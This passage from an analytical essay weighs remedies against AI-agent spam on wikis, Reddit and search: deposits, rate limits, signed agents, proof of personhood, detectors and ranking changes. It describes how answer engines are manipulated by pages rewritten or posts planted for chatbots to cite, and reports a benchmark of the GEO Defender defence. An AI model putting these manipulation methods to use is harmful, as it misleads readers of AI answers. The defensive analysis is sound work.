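A site can return a deposit if the submission turns out to be useful, which puts most of the charge on bad submissions. Take the security reports described earlier, with a reward *b*, a writing cost *m* and a probability *p* of earning the reward. With a deposit *d*, sending a report pays on average when

*p* > (*m* + *d*)/(*b* + *d*)

If the reward is $1,000 and AI writes the report for $1, a deposit of about $249 makes submitting worthwhile only when the report has more than a one in five chance of being right, which is the threshold a day of human work used to set. A flat fee of $199 would have the same effect, but a researcher with a 90% chance of being right would lose $199 to the fee and only about $25 on average to the deposit.

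The deposit would still exclude anyone who can't spare $249, and reporters would have to trust the project to judge them fairly. It would also discourage the people who kept reporting real flaws to curl after the bounty ended, since they would risk money for no reward.

Instead of charging a fee, proof of work makes the sender's computer solve a puzzle that is slow to solve but quick to check. *ClawXiv* (2026), a design for an archive of research by people and AI, would require about one CPU-hour per submission from new authors who had no one to vouch for them. It calls this prohibitive for bulk spam, which seems doubtful. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote a research paper for $2.33. If a CPU-hour costs 5 cents, the puzzle would add about 2% to the cost of a fake paper, and volunteers would still have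 to review it.

ClawXiv's main barrier is that an author already in the archive must endorse each newcomer. This is harder to automate, but one spammer who gets in can admit others unless authors lose something when they endorse junk.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a proposal for checking that a visitor is an AI agent, points out another weakness of a test at the entrance. The visitor can use a model to pass the test once, then do everything else with a cheap script. If passing costs 1 cent and the script then makes 1,000 posts, the test adds a thousandth of a cent to the cost of each post. More frequent tests would close this gap but would also slow down ordinary agents.

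Rate limits have no effect on most people, who never reach them. They restrict an account rather than an operator, however, so they are only as strong as accounts are expensive. If an account costs *a*, may post *L* times a day and lasts *D* days before the site bans it, then each post costs the spammer an extra

*a*/(*LD*)

In the forum example, adding 4 cents to the cost of each post stops spam. An account that makes five posts a day for ten days would have to cost $2 to add that much. If moderators banned it within a day, 20 cents would be enough. Under a limit of 100 posts a day per account, the Moltbook campaign that made 4,999 posts in one minute would have needed 50 accounts, which is a small obstacle on a site with free registration.

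### Making operators answerable

In the lamp sellers' game, an exaggerating seller comes out 1 ahead each week. If the marketplace caught every exaggeration, any penalty above 1 would keep everyone honest. If it caught only one in twenty, the penalty would have to exceed 20. Registration helps by making it easier to find who is responsible, which is one purpose of Wikipedia's rule that bots must name their operators.

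Most websites have no such process. They have relied on visitors' easily copied labels, or on network addresses that many customers of a cloud company may share. Web Bot Auth is a newer method that uses cryptographic signatures. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, it works like this:

1. The operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a fixed address on its own website.
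2. Its agent uses the private key to sign each request, including the name of the site it is contacting and an expiry time.
3. The site, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The site can then allow, limit, block or charge that operator.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, proposed the method in May 2025. That August it began recognising "signed agents", which act for individual users. Lee announced in *The age of agents* that ChatGPT agent was among the first four. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and advises sites to keep relying mainly on older checks. In September 2026 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, adopted the proposal.

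A signature would expose the impostors that Wikimedia's engineer complained about, who sent traffic under AI companies' names. It doesn't help against an agent that leaves its requests unsigned and poses as a person. The design also suits reading better than posting, because by default the signature doesn't cover the body of a request, which carries the text of a post or edit. If someone steals a key, the operator can only remove the key from its own website and wait for other sites to refresh their copies.

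Signatures also identify the agent's service, not the customer behind it. If one customer uses a shared agent to vandalise a wiki, the wiki may have to choose between tolerating the damage and blocking everyone who uses the agent. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, November 2026) describes a remedy called a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. A coalition that hasn't named its members is taking agent identity to the IETF.

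Penalties for named operators already exist. Cloudflare can withdraw verified status from all of an organisation's bots if the organisation repeatedly breaks its policy, so a company can't protect its reputation by confining misbehaviour to one bot. Cloudflare removed the answer engine Perplexity from its verified list for ignoring websites' stated preferences. Since October 2026, it has also continuously checked whether verified bots respect those preferences and slow down when a site asks, because identity alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour (Cloudflare, *Continuous accountability for Verified bots*, 2026).

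These penalties concern how bots crawl websites, not the quality of what they post. Four lamp sellers with properly signed agents would still gain by exaggerating unless the marketplace also penalised exaggeration.

Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signed requests but objects that Cloudflare's version lets the company both decide which agents to trust and control their access to sites. Cloudflare has since proposed registries of signing agents that anyone can write and share. A small wiki could then choose a different registry, but most will probably use whatever their hosting company provides.

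### Checking that a person is there

Reddit, by contrast, mostly checks accounts it has reason to suspect. If an account behaves like a bot, for instance by posting too fast, Reddit may ask for evidence that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if it fails the check. Since 31 March 2026 Reddit has also put an app label on accounts that use permitted automation, and it has asked developers to register them. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports that the company also removes about 100,000 accounts a day.

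The simplest evidence that an account has a human user is a passkey, a login credential that someone typically unlocks on their own device with a fingerprint or code. Reddit admits that this shows only that "a human probably did something", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. One person could do it for a hundred accounts. To enforce a ban or a rate limit, a site has to know that the person opening a new account doesn't already have one.

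World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, offers such a check. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that the person is unique, then issues a digital credential called a World ID. Torpey (2026) reported in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that World made the credential available to Zoom's business customers in October 2026. World's tools for banks, launched the same month, also verify AI agents.

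The privacy objection is that people would have to give sensitive data to companies they may not trust to take part in ordinary online life. Open Rights Group's *Roblox, Reddit and Discord users compelled to use biometric ID system* raised this objection in February 2026 about age checks by a company called Persona, which could require British users to submit facial scans. It also objected to Persona's financial links to Peter Thiel, who co-founded the surveillance company Palantir. Age checks and bot checks have different purposes, but both can collect facial data, which people can't replace if it leaks.

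Reddit replies that it wants to know only that a person exists, not who they are. It prefers outside services that never learn the person's Reddit username and never pass their identity to Reddit. Zero-knowledge proofs make this technically possible by letting someone prove a statement, such as "I am over 18", without revealing the data behind it. World released an open-source toolkit for them in September 2026. This approach addresses worries about what Reddit learns well, but it does less to reassure people who distrust whoever runs the scanner, and it doesn't help those who lose their account because they refuse to be scanned.

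Proof of personhood also can't show who is using the credential. People can rent theirs out, so the remedy works by raising the price of an account, the *a* in the formula above. It wouldn't have stopped TomWikiAssist, which had a real person behind it.

### Detecting what gets through

In July 2026 Reddit said its automated systems caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter, and that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20% in a year. It also says it prevents 23 million views of spam and revokes two million fake votes each day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21*. These are the company's own figures, and outsiders can't tell how much spam it missed.

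Marketers have responded much as the model of filters predicts. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) quotes Shanzila Ahmed, whose company plants posts on Reddit for chatbots to cite. Reddit has removed some of these posts, and Ahmed's response is to "keep pushing out good new content at regular intervals". Some clients have also created their own communities, which makes them the moderators.

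Catching fake votes makes them more expensive to use, but they start out very cheap. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found upvotes on sale for 2 cents and estimated that 40 cents' worth could lift a post into the range that chatbots quote. The buyer would need to spend 80 cents if Reddit revoked half of the upvotes, and $40 if it revoked 99%. Even $40 is cheap advertising for a mattress company.

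Another problem with detectors of AI-written text is that their usefulness depends on how common such text is. Suppose a site runs a detector on 10,000 posts, and it catches 80% of the AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. That 1% false-positive rate was the target in the Princeton study of Wikipedia.

| AI share of posts | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
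|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 5% | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 50 | 1% |

On a site with little AI text, most flags are false. Someone who writes 100 posts has a 63% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because someone whose style resembles a chatbot's will be flagged repeatedly. A flag can therefore justify a moderator checking a post's sources, but it is a poor reason to ban the author. Reddit lets each community set its own standards on AI-written posts and focuses on whether accounts belong to people.

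Wrongly banned people can appeal, but this takes time for both them and the reviewers. Volunteers at BotDefense, a project that began listing Reddit bots in 2019, spent "countless hours" reviewing accounts and appeals. When the project announced it was closing, it was reversing about four bans a month. We can't work out an error rate from this, because some wrongly banned people never appeal.

### Defending answer engines

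Publishers who optimise for answer engines often keep a page's facts and change only how it presents them, so checking the facts doesn't reveal the manipulation. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a defence called GEO Defender. For each question, they took ten web pages and used one of seven optimisation methods to rewrite one page. A ranker chose five of the ten pages, and a language model used those five to write an answer.

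The defence combines a ranker with a set of written lessons for the answering model. The ranker is trained on pairs of pages to place the original version of a page, and another relevant page, above the rewritten version. Another model compiled the lessons by comparing answers that relied on rewritten pages with answers that didn't. The table gives averages for five answering models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

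| Defence | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of other pages, relative to answers without manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Filter for unusual wording | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning in the instructions | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The filter failed because optimised pages read normally. The warning helped a little, partly because it made some models use less evidence of any kind. In a test with GPT-5.5, either half of GEO Defender alone cut use of the rewritten page from 45% to about 10%, and the two together cut it to 5%. The defence worked less evenly on four rewriting methods it was not trained on, but it still helped.

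Half the pages reached the model, so it would have used some of them even if nobody had rewritten them. The 6% rate is therefore probably lower than the original pages would have had. If that held on the live web, optimisation would reduce a publisher's exposure and remove the reason to do it, which is a much stronger effect than merely hiding the results.

But the defence can't separate manipulation from honest improvement. Li and colleagues accept that the two differ in intent, not method, so a publisher that adds an accurate statistic to help readers could lose its place too. The test also had only one rewritten page in each set of ten. If all ten publishers had optimised their pages, there would be no untouched page to promote. None of the seven methods was designed to beat this defence, but a publisher could train an agent to do so, as Mordo and colleagues did against ordinary rankers.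 If publishers find ways around most of the defence, it becomes a partial one, and partial defences can backfire when rivals have been holding back.

### What Ostrom's conditions require

Shared fisheries and pastures don't always collapse. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared resources for generations, often without private ownership or state control. She identified eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to meet. Wikis meet more of these conditions than an open search index, where any web page can compete for a place.

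| Ostrom's condition | Wiki | Open search index |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | Partly, if editing requires an account | No, anyone can publish a page |
| Rules fit local conditions | Yes, each wiki writes its own | Partly, since one company sets rules for every subject |
| Users help make the rules | Yes for editors, rarely for agents' operators | No, the company decides |
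| Monitors are users or answer to them | Yes, if the wiki has active editors | No, they answer to the company |
| Penalties rise with repeated offences | Only if offenders keep their accounts | Only if offenders keep their sites |
| Disputes are cheap to settle | Sometimes, on discussion pages | Only by appeal to the company |
| Outside authorities let users organise | Usually | Yes, but publishers have no joint body that runs the index |
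| Large systems have smaller units within them | Yes on Wikipedia, with its language editions | Hardly |

Large numbers weaken monitoring and rule-making first. A villager who reports a neighbour's extra cows protects a noticeable share of their own grazing, while a reader who reports one spam post among thousands gains almost nothing.

Anonymity is less of a problem when people keep the same pseudonym. Many wiki editors use pseudonyms, and someone who has spent ten years building a reputation under one has plenty to lose. But other users need to see what someone has done under a pseudonym. PPC Land reports that when Reddit let people hide their posting history, moderators noticed bot farms using the feature to avoid detection.

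Replaceable accounts do the most to weaken the rules that protect shared spaces. Rising penalties work only if a repeat offender can be recognized, and a ban sets an offender back only by the money and effort it takes to open a new account. If opening one is free and effortless, every offender can start over at the first warning. A wiki also can't exclude someone who returns under another name. One operator can even take over the rule-making by using fake accounts to cast a thousand votes. A wiki can respond by granting editing rights slowly, so that new accounts can do less than old ones. But an AI agent can wait, and people already buy and sell old Reddit accounts.

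Ostrom's field evidence comes from villages and fisheries, not shared information spaces. Wikipedia meets most of her conditions and had few conflicts between bots. This is encouraging, but the bots' operators had little reason for conflict.

### Changing what a high rank is worth

A search company can change its ranking without finding out who owns a page or getting publishers to agree. In the lamp sellers' game, a seller who exaggerates a listing gains 3 and bears 2 of the damage. If the marketplace ranked listings partly by how often buyers returned the goods, and this cut the gain from 3 to 1.5, sellers would lose by exaggerating. The rule can miss some false claims and still work, as long as it brings the gain below the share of the damage that sellers already bear.

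Such a rule also applies to new accounts. Delivery-Evidence Credit rewards sites that have supplied useful documents before, so an operator who abandons a site loses its record. This restores some of the disadvantage of starting again, which honest newcomers also face. Well-meant rules can also have side effects, such as when rankings that reward variety leave publishers with no stable outcome.

The reasoning behind these designs is stronger than the evidence for them. The evidence comes from proofs, simulations and small contests, in which the ranker usually has a good measure of what users want. Google's spam updates changed the ranking in a real search engine, but their effect on review spam was mostly temporary.

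### Evidence and costs compared

| Remedy | Best available evidence | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | In use on blockchains; modelled effect | Honest authors, above all poor or unpaid ones |
| Deposits and proof of work | Calculations and designs | Newcomers |
| Rate limits | Before-and-after figures from Moltbook | Very active users |
| Signed agents | In use since 2025; effect on spam unknown | Small operators who don't sign |
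| Proof of personhood | In use; effect on spam unknown | People who won't or can't be scanned |
| Platform detection | Reddit's own figures | Moderators and wrongly flagged people |
| Answer-engine defences | One benchmark | Honest publishers who optimise |
| Community governance | Long field studies, mostly of natural resources | Volunteers |
| New ranking rules | Simulations and proofs | New sites and some readers |

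None of the field evidence includes a similar site that went without the remedy over the same period, so it can't show how much of any improvement came from the remedy. Sites also tend to introduce several remedies at once. Reddit began labelling bots, checking suspicious accounts and using language models to find spam within a few months of one another.

Unpaid people still do much of the work. Volunteer moderators made more than 52% of Reddit's removals in the second half of 2025, despite its automated systems. Charging agents for access could move some money from their operators to the sites that bear the cost. Cloudflare began testing such charges in July 2025, and by September 2026 more than half of the traffic to its customers' sites was automated, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). Charging for reading could help a site like Wikimedia's pay its server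 bills, but it wouldn't stop anyone from posting.

Restrictions can also inconvenience readers. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* that in August 2026 Reddit was restricting access for people who don't log in. Requiring a login makes automated visitors easier to limit, but it also hinders people who only want to read one old answer.
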